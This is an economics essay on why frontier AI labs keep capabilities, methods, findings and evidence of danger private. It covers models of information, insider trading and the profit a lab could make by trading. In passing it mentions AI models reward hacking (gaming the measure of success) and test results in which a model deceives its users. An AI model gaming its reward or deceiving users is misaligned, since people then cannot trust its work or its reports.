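# Why returns from frontier AI capabilities push labs toward secrecy

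## What an AI lab can keep private, and how it can earn from it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and SpaceXAI. Each publishes some facts about its models and keeps others private.

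One economic explanation for AI labs' secrecy is that an advanced model earns its developer money because others lack one like it. Disclosure removes that advantage, so a lab that wants the money has to hold something back. This explanation doesn't distinguish among several kinds of secrecy and ways of making money, and it fits some combinations much better than others.

### What a model costs to make, and to copy

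Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the data and tasks its developer gives it. This takes thousands of specialised chips to supply the computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and found that the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 each year.

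Final training runs take up the smaller part of a lab's research compute budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and basic research. Budgets have since grown a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

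So most of what OpenAI bought with that $5 billion was knowledge of which ideas work. Economists call such knowledge non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A good is excludable if its owner can stop people who have not paid from using it. A training recipe is excludable while it stays secret, but hardly at all afterwards. Use of a model is rival, because a lab's chips can serve many customers at once but have a limited total capacity, and whatever one customer uses is unavailable to the rest. A lab can therefore meter the use of its model and charge for it, much as a power company does, without giving away the knowledge behind it.

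Denain and Wu list several ways a lab's knowledge reaches its rivals. Rivals read publications and hear rumours. They study how a model behaves and infer its design. They also train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Sometimes rivals learn only that something is possible, and concentrate their efforts on it.

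If followers save on exploration, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax spent about 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai, another Chinese company, spent about 12%, close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Copying very plausibly costs less than discovery, but nobody outside the labs has measured the difference well.

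The law can make knowledge excludable even when it is not secret. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention and in return forbids others to use it for a time. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that economists have worked out the case for patents in detail, weighing the reward to inventors against the cost of monopoly, but have no equally robust account of trade secrets. Labs protect much of what they know as trade secrets.

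### Five things a lab can withhold

A lab can hide that a capability exists. Suppose a lab finds in testing that its model forecasts company earnings better than any analyst, and tells nobody. Rivals then have no reason to look for the same ability.

A lab can also announce a capability without releasing the model publicly. *Release tension* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic described how well its Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws, but let only a selected group of companies use it. The year before, OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described that model as still months from release.

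The method is the knowledge needed to build the model: algorithms, data, training recipe and weights. People who pay for ChatGPT receive answers but not the weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, a practice known as open weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run the models.

A finding is a result that someone gets by using a model, such as a proof, a drug candidate or a software flaw. A lab can sell the model to anyone and still keep its own findings private. For instance, if its researchers use the model to identify a promising compound, they do not have to publish its structure.

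The last item is evidence of danger, such as test results in which a model deceives its users or gives real help with a weapon. It is easy to confuse with safety techniques. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives commercial reasons for keeping safety work private, one being that safer models are often more useful. A lab that can stop its models from reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) has a better product and may not want to share the fix. The fix is part of the method, but the test results that revealed the problem are evidence of danger, and the lab could publish them without sharing the fix.

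The categories overlap in at least one important case, when a model discovers a better way to train models and the finding becomes part of the lab's method.

### Four ways to earn

The most direct way for a lab to earn from a capability it keeps private is trading. A lab could have its model read company accounts within seconds of publication and buy or sell shares before prices adjust.

Selling use of the model is an AI lab's main business today. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) includes subscriptions, seats for business users, and API fees in this category. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model.

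A lab can also use its model in a business of its own and keep the profit on the product instead of charging others for the tool. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that began inside Google DeepMind, is developing its own drug candidates. Anthropic bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio. Running such a business can be hard to distinguish from selling use of the model. In one case that Peterson describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments in protein synthesis, Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory, and the two companies reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. The companies have not published the terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI receives only usage fees or has a share in the business through a royalty.

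Software is the nearest market for this strategy. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that competitors with older models cannot match. The lab would lose most of its API revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea.

Finally, a lab can use the model to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and cites Altman's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering as a plan built around this loop, with a warning that the company will lose to its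 rivals if it does not close the loop. The lab earns from this only indirectly, when it later trades with the better model, sells it or puts it to work.

The grid below pairs each of the five items with each of the four ways of earning. Each cell describes the loss a lab might fear from disclosure, but not how large that loss would be.

| What the lab discloses | Trading | Selling use of the model | Its own business | Building the next model |
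|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Other traders look for the same edge | Rivals speed up, but buyers have to know of it | Competitors prepare for its entry | Rivals speed up |
| Access to the model | Customers make the same trades | Distillation; otherwise none, since access is the product | Competitors use the same tool | Rivals use it in their own research |
| The method | Rivals build an equal trader | Rivals sell the same service and the price falls | Competitors build their own | The lead goes |
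| Findings | Prices move before the lab has bought | Little; findings advertise the model | Competitors copy, unless a patent stops them | Rivals adopt any advance in training |
| Evidence of danger | Little, unless the news itself moves prices | Customers leave or regulators intervene | Regulators restrict the use | Regulators or staff slow the work |

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for expecting secrecy has four premises.

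1. The return on an advanced capability comes from having what others lack.
2. Disclosure or release gives it to them.
3. So disclosure ends the return.
4. Labs need the return to recover their costs.

Therefore labs withhold.

The first premise is consistent with non-rivalry, because knowledge is not used up when others use it, but the profit from it may be. A tip about tomorrow's share price is worthless once a million people have read it, though a proof would still be true. Products lie somewhere between. In Antoine Cournot's textbook model of competition, buyers pay a price P = a − bQ when sellers offer a total quantity Q, and production costs nothing. A single seller earns a²/4b. Two sellers earn a²/9b each, which is 44% of the single seller's profit, and their combined profit is 11% lower than the single seller's. Sharing a capability with one equal competitor thus costs its owner more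 than half the profit. If the two sell identical products and compete on price alone, the profit falls to zero.

The second premise is the least precise part of the argument, because "it" can refer to any of the five rows of the grid, and disclosing one row does not disclose the rest. A customer with access to a model does not have the method behind it, though distillation may reveal part of that method. A competitor who reads a patent gains the knowledge but not the right to use it. A general conclusion about secrecy would require showing that each kind of disclosure gives away what earns the money, and this looks doubtful for several cells.

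The third premise is too strong, even where the second holds. Disclosure lowers the return, but the loss can be anywhere from slight to total. The loss is also delayed, because a rival with the full recipe must still get the chips and run the training, and the lab can earn a good deal in the meantime.

There is no doubt about the costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven of the company's infrastructure contracts to $630 billion and reports that Anthropic must pay 70% of that sum whether or not it uses the capacity. But the fourth premise needs some care. Money already spent is no reason to prefer one policy over another, and a lab whose model had cost nothing would still want to earn more from it. Costs matter because investors will pay for the next model only if they expect the lab to keep enough of the returns. Economists call this ability to keep returns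 appropriability. Investors don't need the lab to keep as much as possible. In the second quarter of 2026, while selling the use of its models widely, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion against compute costs of $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

There are three main replies to the argument as a whole. The first is that labs must release models to sell access to them. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the need for revenue and investment was the most common reason researchers gave for expecting labs to deploy their models publicly. The second is that labs hold models back because they fear misuse or lack computing power. *Release tension* mentions both reasons in the case of Mythos. The third is that openness can be profitable, because it attracts outside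 developers whose adoption may strengthen the lab's position later. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* tries to estimate this trade-off.

### Two senses of informational rent

Economists use the term "informational rent" for the extra return a party earns from knowing something others do not. They use it in two settings, and what a lab would lose through disclosure depends on the setting.

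In markets, the rent is the profit from knowing more than other traders. A lab earns this rent if it learns from its model that a drug trial will fail and sells the drug maker's shares before anyone else knows. The rent lasts until the share price reflects the information.

In contract and regulation theory, the rent is the surplus a party keeps because a regulator or partner cannot see its costs. Suppose a government pays a lab to run q safety tests. Each test costs the lab either a low amount, c, or a high amount, C, but the government cannot tell which. To be sure the lab agrees, the government must offer Cq, enough to cover the high cost. If the true cost is low, the lab keeps (C − c)q. For five tests that cost either $6 million or $10 million each, a low-cost lab keeps $20 million. The government can reduce this sum by ordering fewer tests from a lab that reports high costs, or it can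 pay for an audit.

Labs are well placed to earn this surplus. *An Economy of AI Agents* contrasts them with drug makers, who must let inspectors into their factories, and with taxpayers, whose financial records the authorities can demand. Governments have not yet settled what to require of AI firms, so they do not know what information they are entitled to see. The firms may have considerable room to manipulate what they share.

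A lab loses its trading profit when the market learns the secret, but it loses the surplus from hidden costs when a particular regulator or partner learns it, even if no rival ever does. Confidential inspection would therefore preserve a lab's trading profits and its lead over competitors, provided the inspectors kept quiet. A lab that resists such inspection may fear leaks, or it may be protecting money that depends on the regulator's ignorance.

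## The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox and how far it applies to AI labs

A trader who profits from private information also reveals some of it. Buying pushes the price up, and anyone watching the price can guess that somebody has good news. If people could infer all of the information from the price, nobody would have a reason to pay for research. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their model is the most exact version of the claim that costly knowledge has to stay partly private.

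### The model step by step

Traders can hold two assets. The safe one pays a fixed return R. The risky one, such as a share in a drug maker, pays

u = θ + ε

where θ is a part that anyone can learn by paying a cost c, and ε is a part that nobody can learn in advance. A careful reading of the company's trial data might reveal θ, but no amount of reading would predict a factory fire. The traders start out alike, with the same dislike of risk, and each decides whether to pay. A share λ of them pay and become informed.

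The supply of the risky asset, x, varies at random, and the uninformed traders cannot see it. Economists often attribute this variation to noise traders, people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash to buy a house.

An informed trader demands (θ − RP)/(aσ²) units of the risky asset, where P is its price, a measures the trader's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of ε. Informed traders therefore buy more when θ is high. Uninformed traders see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices relate to payoffs, so they treat a high price as a sign of a high θ. The sign is imperfect because the price may also be high when few units are on offer.

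Grossman and Stiglitz prove that watching the price is equivalent to observing

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average supply. The second term is the noise that hides θ. It shrinks as λ grows, since more informed traders means more buying and selling in response to θ. Each new informed trader therefore makes the price more revealing and reduces the advantage of being informed. Traders keep switching from one group to the other until both do equally well, after counting the cost c.

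### Why a fully revealing price cannot last

If the supply never varies, then x = x̄, the noise disappears, and the price reveals θ completely as soon as anyone is informed. Each informed trader, as one among many, assumes that the price will stay just as informative without them, so they expect to be able to stop paying for information and read θ from the price for free. All the others reason the same way, so everyone stops paying.

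But then the price contains no information about θ, and a single trader who paid c would know more than the rest of the market. If c is low enough, someone pays, and the cycle starts again. The model therefore has no equilibrium, either with informed traders or without them.

Random supply solves the problem by letting the informed keep part of their secret. To measure how much, let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ. It is 0 when the price reveals nothing about θ and 1 when it reveals everything. Let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, which measures the quality of the information on sale. The two groups do equally well when

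e^(2ac) = 1 + n(1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side is the uninformed traders' uncertainty about the payoff divided by the informed traders' uncertainty. Rearranging gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

which holds whenever some traders, but not all, are informed.

This example uses a = 2 and n = 1, so the knowable and unknowable parts of the return vary equally, and assumes the safe asset pays no interest. If information costs 0.05, then 1 − ρ² = e^0.2 − 1, or about 0.22, and ρ² is about 0.78. If the cost falls to 0.01, ρ² rises to about 0.96, so cheaper information makes prices more informative. If the cost is above about 0.17, nobody buys information and the price carries no information.

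The condition does not depend on the amount of noise. More noise hides the secret better, but this leads more traders to buy the information, and the two effects cancel exactly. If θ and ε each have a variance of 1 and the supply has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 37.5% of traders buy the information when it costs 0.05. Doubling the supply's standard deviation doubles that share to 75% and leaves ρ² at 0.78.

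In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, informed traders gain exactly enough to cover the cost of their information, because if they gained more, more people would buy it. To do better, a trader must get the information for less than everyone else pays. Suppose a lab can use its AI model to work out θ for 0.01 while other traders pay 0.05. The lab gains 0.04 each time, provided it trades too little to move the price (Albert Kyle modelled the larger trader's problem in 1985). If the lab then sold the AI model to everyone at cost, the price would come to reveal 96% of the signal and the lab's gain would disappear.

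### When a secret earns nothing even if it is kept

Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for information. Two years later, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that traders may be unable to profit from private information even if they get it for free. Their no-trade theorem assumes that rational traders start with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that suits their needs. It also assumes that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

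One trader then receives good news about a share and offers to buy it for $50. The owner realizes that the only possible reason for the offer is news that the share is worth more, and refuses. Any other offer fails for the same reason, so nobody trades.

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model without noise, informed traders cannot recover their costs because the price reveals what they know. In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, a trader can keep the information entirely secret and still earn nothing from it, because nobody will take the other side without a separate reason to trade. A lab that speculates in shares therefore depends on noise traders. A lab that sells the use of its model does not, because its customers want the work done and will pay for it even if they know exactly what the model can do.

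### What happens to returns after disclosure

Academics have spent decades publishing patterns that appear to predict share prices, so stock-market research can test how quickly disclosure erodes a return. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the predictor ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. They compared returns during the years the original study covered, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication.

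The strategies earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original years. Returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after it. Some of the 26% drop probably came from traders who had already learned of the patterns, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research. Trading volume in the affected shares rose after publication, which fits this explanation.

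Some of the returns remained, however, and they fell less for shares that were hard to trade or risky to bet on. The knowledge was public in these cases too, but acting on it was expensive.

It is somewhat unclear how much of the decline publication caused. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compares published predictors with patterns found by a mechanical search through 29,000 accounting strategies. The two groups had similar returns after the original sample periods. If patterns from a mechanical search fade about as much as published ones, part of the decline probably has other causes, such as traders discovering the patterns themselves.

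The evidence on language models is more recent and weaker. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then calculated the return from trading on its answers. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above the risk-free rate, divided by the variability of that excess return) was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

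Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that adoption reduced the profits. The dates are a reason for caution, because most of the drop from 6.54 to 3.68 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, found that returns of strategies built on pretrained forecasting models declined between 2023 and 2025, but did not change abruptly when developers published the models.

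Data from actual funds also show an advantage that shrinks gradually. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that hedge funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds in the early years, but their lead then declined, even among early adopters. But *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds adopting generative AI after ChatGPT's launch earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that did not. Other kinds of investment company gained nothing, although they could all use ChatGPT too. Sheng and colleagues trace part of the hedge funds' gain to their AI talent, so a widely available tool can evidently still bring a private return to firms with the skill to use it.

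Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, predict much faster erosion. In their model, AI investors learn from the same data and so make the same trades. When 70% of institutions use AI, a profitable signal loses half its value in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. These figures come from assumed parameters and simulated data, not observed trades. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that the returns of AI hedge funds move together less than those of other hedge funds, which is hard to reconcile with AI funds all making the same trades.

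### Can AI traders read a price?

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, uninformed traders can work out what a price implies. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI models can do this in 4,076 small prediction markets. Three AI traders each received private clues, such as whether a company's sales in one country would exceed a million. They took turns trading a security that paid 1 if the company reached a profit target and 0 otherwise. The combined clues were enough to determine the payoff. Because the traders received their clues for free, the experiment tested how well prices spread information, not whether anyone would pay for it.

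In the easiest version, each trader saw one clue, and the security paid out if at least two of the three clues were "yes". If the first trader's clue is "yes", they should move the price to 0.75. A second trader with a "yes" can infer the first clue from that price and move the price to 1.

In the hardest version, each trader saw two of the three clues, and the security paid out only if exactly two of the three were "yes". All three were "yes". The first trader sees two "yes" clues, cannot tell whether the third is also "yes", and sets the price at 0.5. The second is in the same position and leaves the price there. The third trader should reason that if the clue it cannot see were "no", the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 1. Since the price did not move, the third trader can conclude that the security will pay nothing.

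Galanis ran the first markets in January 2026 and repeated the test in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns below give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price.

| Difficulty | Median price of the true outcome, January | Correct: four most capable January teams | Correct: April models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
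| Medium | almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better in all but the hardest markets, where two thirds of their prices ended near 0.5. In those markets, 10% of their prices were confidently wrong, compared with 30% for all the January teams. Galanis notes that people in similar experiments also rarely get beyond two steps of this kind of reasoning. Private information may therefore stay hidden even when everyone can see the price, if inferring it takes enough steps.

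The experiment also provides some evidence on whether the return comes from having what others lack. Galanis estimated how each trader's profit varied with its model's score on a general index of AI capability. An extra point in the trader's own score was associated with about £14 more profit, and an extra point in its group's average score with about £11 less. One trader's extra point raises the average of its three-trader group by a third of a point, so a one-point improvement is worth about £10 to a trader if no one else in the group has it, but only about £3 to each trader if all three do. These estimates depend on only four of the twelve groups, because in the other eight all three traders used the same model.

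### From traders to labs

A frontier lab also spends heavily to learn things that rivals can partly infer from its models' outputs, its demonstrations and its hiring. A lab that suddenly recruits a dozen specialists in one training technique reveals information, much as a trader does by bidding up a share. These signals are also noisy, because companies exaggerate and pick their best demonstrations from many attempts, and an impressive result may come from a new idea or just from more computing power.

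But a trader who infers θ from a price can use it at once, for the cost of placing an order, whereas a rival that infers what a lab's model can do still has to build a comparable model or copy some of its abilities through distillation. Both take chips and time. Good hints could spare the rival much of the exploratory research, but they would not let it catch up immediately.

That delay may be enough to pay for the research. Suppose a capability costs $1.2 billion to develop, stays valuable for 24 months, and earns $100 million a month while only one lab has it. Under Cournot's model of competition, the lab's monthly earnings fall to 44% of that once an equal rival arrives. If the rival arrived on the first day, the lab would take in about $1.07 billion and lose money. It would break even with a lead of about two and a half months and take in $1.4 billion with a lead of six months. If the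 two labs competed on price alone and earned nothing once the rival arrived, the first lab would need a one-year lead to break even.

The lab would prefer total secrecy for all 24 months because it would bring in $2.4 billion. But the paradox is about what makes people willing to pay for knowledge, and a temporary, partial advantage is enough to do that.

The collapse in the noiseless market also depends on having many traders who each assume that the price will stay informative without them. With only about five labs at the frontier, none can safely assume that the others will do its research for it. A lab can also choose what to demonstrate and when, whereas a small trader in the model cannot control what the price reveals.

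The paradox applies most directly to a lab that trades on its model's forecasts. It applies less to a lab that sells access to its model, because that lab has to advertise what the model can do. The paradox gives a lab no reason to hide evidence of danger, unless that evidence would also help rivals catch up.

The Grossman–Stiglitz model does give one reason to expect more secrecy. In the worked example, 4% of the signal has to stay hidden when information costs 0.01, and 22% when it costs 0.05. Training costs have been rising fast, so labs may need to protect a larger part of their advantage than they once did, unless their revenue grows as fast. Even at the higher cost, though, the price reveals more than three-quarters of what the informed traders know, and they still find the information worth buying.

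## How much a lab could earn by trading on what it knows

A trader with private information sometimes wants to make it public. Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), starting from a distinction between foreknowledge and discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually learn, such as next week's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether an alloy with a very high melting point is possible. A lab has foreknowledge if its model forecasts a company's earnings a week before the company reports them, and it has made a discovery if the model finds a new drug compound.

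### The corn speculator

Hirshleifer's example has a single good, corn, and two possible futures. Everyone owns 100 units of corn today and a claim on next year's harvest, which will be 200 units each in state a and 80 in state b. Everyone thinks state a has a 60% chance. People can trade these claims today. A claim to one unit in state a costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in state b costs 0.5, because corn will be scarcer then. Each person's holdings are therefore worth

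100 + (0.3 × 200) + (0.5 × 80) = 200

Now one speculator learns for certain that state a will occur and spends the whole 200 on state-a claims, buying about 667 of them at 0.3 each. When the news comes out, the price of a claim rises to 0.5 and the speculator's wealth rises to 333.3.

Nobody has grown more corn, so the trader's gain comes entirely from the people who sold their state-a claims too cheaply. If everyone had heard the news at the same time, prices would have changed, but each person would have had the same harvest. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for the news.

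This holds for what he calls pure exchange, where people can trade but not produce. If they can still decide what to plant, public news helps them choose the right crop. News that stays private does not help even then. The speculator will keep planting for state b, knowing it will never come, because other people still pay the old price for that crop.

The speculator's wealth reaches 333.3 only when the price moves, and the price moves only when others learn the news, so the speculator gains by publicising it after buying. A lab that found a flaw in a drug maker's trial would want to bet against the company first and then reveal the flaw as soon as possible. This fits poorly with the argument that disclosure ends the return, because here the lab needs disclosure to earn the return.

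### Inventors who bet on their own inventions

Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years suing people who copied it, mostly without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could also have profited by buying land suited to growing cotton, or sites along the likely shipping routes, because he knew before anyone else that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process. A lab about to release a model that does routine legal work could similarly profit by trading shares in companies that sell legal software, if the law allows it.

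Hirshleifer argues that the profit an inventor can make by trading has no fixed relation to the value of the invention. A small change in locomotive design might lead planners to move a whole railway line, which would make some landowners rich and ruin others. A mathematical proof might be a far greater achievement and affect no prices. Inventors therefore can't always earn enough by trading first and then publishing everything, so trading doesn't remove the need for patents or secret methods.

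Inventors also have limited money to bet with. Outside investors could supply more, but an inventor has to persuade them that the information is good without revealing it. And an inventor who correctly forecasts an invention's effect can still be wrong about the price. The gin pushed the price of cotton down, but Whitney could not rule out a bad harvest or a war pushing it up.

### Why an informed trader buys slowly

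Hirshleifer's speculator can buy 667 claims at 0.3 each because he is too small to affect prices. A lab with billions to invest could not buy everything at the starting price, because its own buying would raise it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) works out how much an informed trader should buy when buying moves the price.

In his model, one insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who set the price and take the other side of every order, see only the total of all orders. Heavy buying may come from the insider or from chance, so the market makers raise the price by an amount m for each share of net buying.

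If the price starts at p and the insider knows that the true value is v, buying x shares brings an expected profit of

(v − p − mx)x

The insider's profit is greatest when x = (v − p)/2m. By then, the insider's own buying has closed half the gap between price and value. Buying more would add more to the cost of the rest of the order than the extra shares would earn.

Competition among the dealers leads them to set m = s/2z, where s is the standard deviation of the share's value and z is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The insider's profit, averaged over all the news that might come, is then

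½ × s × z

Suppose a share trades at $100, s is $5 and z is 100,000 shares. Each 1,000 shares of net buying then raises the price by 2.5 cents. An insider who learns that the share is worth $105 buys 100,000 shares. This raises the expected price to $102.50, leaving an expected profit of $2.50 a share, or $250,000 in total. The formula gives the same figure for the average profit.

With many rounds of trading, the insider can earn more by splitting the order, but needs secrecy for as long as the buying lasts. The early purchases go through close to the old price, and the noise traders' orders help hide each one. Kyle shows that if trading is continuous, the expected profit doubles, to $500,000 in this example, and the price reaches the true value only at the end of the day.

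A lab that traded every day would also want to hide how well its model could forecast prices. Dealers choose m according to how much they think informed traders know. Suppose a lab's model can foresee price movements twice as large as the dealers expect any insider to foresee. In the single-round version of Kyle's model, the lab's average profit is four times the usual amount until the dealers realize this, and twice the usual amount after they adjust m. The lab could reveal each forecast as soon as it had traded on it, but it would want to hide for much longer that it had such a model.

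### What private information about US shares is worth

In Kyle's model, the insider's gains equal the noise traders' losses. Kadan and Manela (2026) used this equality in *The Value of Information* to estimate how much all informed traders together can make from US shares.

Kadan and Manela could not observe which orders came from noise traders. In the theory, however, informed traders spread their orders smoothly to avoid moving the price, so sudden minute-to-minute swings in buying and selling come almost entirely from noise traders. Kadan and Manela therefore multiplied each minute's price change by that minute's net buying and added up the results. If purchases exceed sales by 10,000 shares in a minute and the price rises by two cents, that minute adds $200 to the noise traders' estimated losses.

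The estimates cover 8,300 US common stocks between September 2003 and December 2024, excluding shares that cost less than $5. For the average stock, informed traders would pay $13,700 a day, or $3.5 million a year, to know at each day's close the price at the next day's close. That is small compared with the average company's market value of about $10 billion. Information about Tesla was worth roughly ten times the average, and information about any company was worth about three and a half times as much as usual on days when the company reported earnings.

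For all the stocks together, private information was worth 0.04% of market value a year. According to *Research Quarterly* (2026) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, American listed companies were worth $78.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so 0.04% would be about $31 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $46 billion a year, or about $24 billion after compute costs. To match that $24 billion by trading, a lab would have to capture more than three-quarters of all the profit from private information about US shares. Capturing a tenth would still be an extraordinary result for one trader, but it would bring in only about $3 billion before the lab paid for its own forecasts.

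These figures give some reason to doubt that the first lab to build a generally intelligent system would simply make its money in the markets. At a public interview in May 2019, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not know how it would earn revenue, and that it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. He did not say that the answer would be trading, though the remark can sound like a plan to trade, and OpenAI went on to sell subscriptions.

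### Why the estimate could be too low

The $31 billion covers only American shares. SIFMA (2026) valued the world's listed shares at $157.8 trillion in 2025, of which the United States accounted for 43.7%. If private information is worth the same proportion of share value elsewhere, the worldwide figure is about $63 billion, excluding bonds, currencies, commodities and options.

Kadan and Manela also measured the value of the information that traders actually had, so a much better forecaster might earn more than their estimate. As the example of the dealers shows, a trader whose ability nobody suspects can make more than the usual profit for a while. Their estimate is also an average, and rare events can be worth far more. At a given price impact, profit in Kyle's model rises with the square of the price movement the insider foresees, so foreseeing one fall of 20% is worth as much as foreseeing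 a hundred falls of 2%. A lab that knows its next release will disrupt an industry may have such rare information.

The estimate may miss another source of profit. Kadan and Manela were puzzled by how small their number was. Over the same years, investors paid an extra 0.50% of market value annually for active management over passively holding the whole market, more than ten times what Kadan and Manela estimated the managers could have made from private information. Most of the explanations they considered either fail to account for the gap or widen it. Systematic mistakes by some investors, such as buying on news that the price already reflects, might help explain it. Those investors' losses then go beyond the price movements that the method counts. Barber and colleagues estimated that individual investors in Taiwan lost 0.6% of market value a year to poor stock-picking in the late 1990s.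 If American investors make mistakes on anything like that scale, a good forecaster could gain far more than $31 billion.

### Why it could be too high

All informed traders share this total, and a lab would be competing with firms that only trade. Some of these firms now train their own AI models. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that the trading firm Jane Street bought $6 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and that a competing trading firm, Hudson River Trading, trains models in a Norwegian data centre.

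According to Blockworks, these firms build their own models because those sold by OpenAI and Anthropic are not good enough at turning years of market data into a price prediction for the next two minutes. The trading firms have that data, and Jane Street's runs to petabytes. Some of Jane Street's strategies also require a response within 100 nanoseconds, and an advanced language model might be a million times slower, so large models are more useful for trades that last a minute or more. A lab with the best general model would therefore not automatically have the best trading model.

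Jane Street reported a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is $41 billion at an annual rate, more than the $31 billion estimated value of all private information about US shares. Both figures can be right, because Jane Street also trades other assets and in other countries, and market makers earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, even when they know no more than their customers. Still, its results suggest that $31 billion may not be a ceiling on what a trading business can make. They also show how much money an established competitor could spend on making the same forecasts as a lab.

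Kadan and Manela's method has its own upward bias. It counts everything noise traders lose, but market makers keep some of that. A cautious trader would also pay less for a risky profit than its average value.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One of them handled legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. The following Tuesday, investors sold large numbers of shares in software and legal-information companies. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by more than 15% in a day.

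The usual way to profit from a fall in a share price is short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Selling pushes the price down before the news arrives, so how much someone with advance notice could have made depends on how much selling the market can absorb. In Kadan and Manela's data, $1 million of net orders moves the price of the median stock, whose company is worth around $1 billion, by about 1%. Larger companies' shares are much harder to move. Kadan and Manela's regressions imply that it takes roughly $60 million to move the shares of a $40 billion company by 1%.

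Under Kyle's rule for a single order, a trader who knows for certain that such a company's shares will fall by 15% sells $450 million of shares. The sale pushes the price down by 7.5%, and the trader profits from the remaining 7.5%, making about $34 million. A trader who can sell in many small pieces continues until the price has fallen by the full 15%. This trader sells $900 million of shares, at prices averaging 7.5% below the starting point, and makes about $68 million.

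Repeating the trade in twenty companies of the same size would yield at most $1.4 billion, and probably less, because dealers who saw heavy selling across a whole industry would suspect that the sellers knew something they didn't. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion from its customers about every eleven days in the second quarter of 2026.

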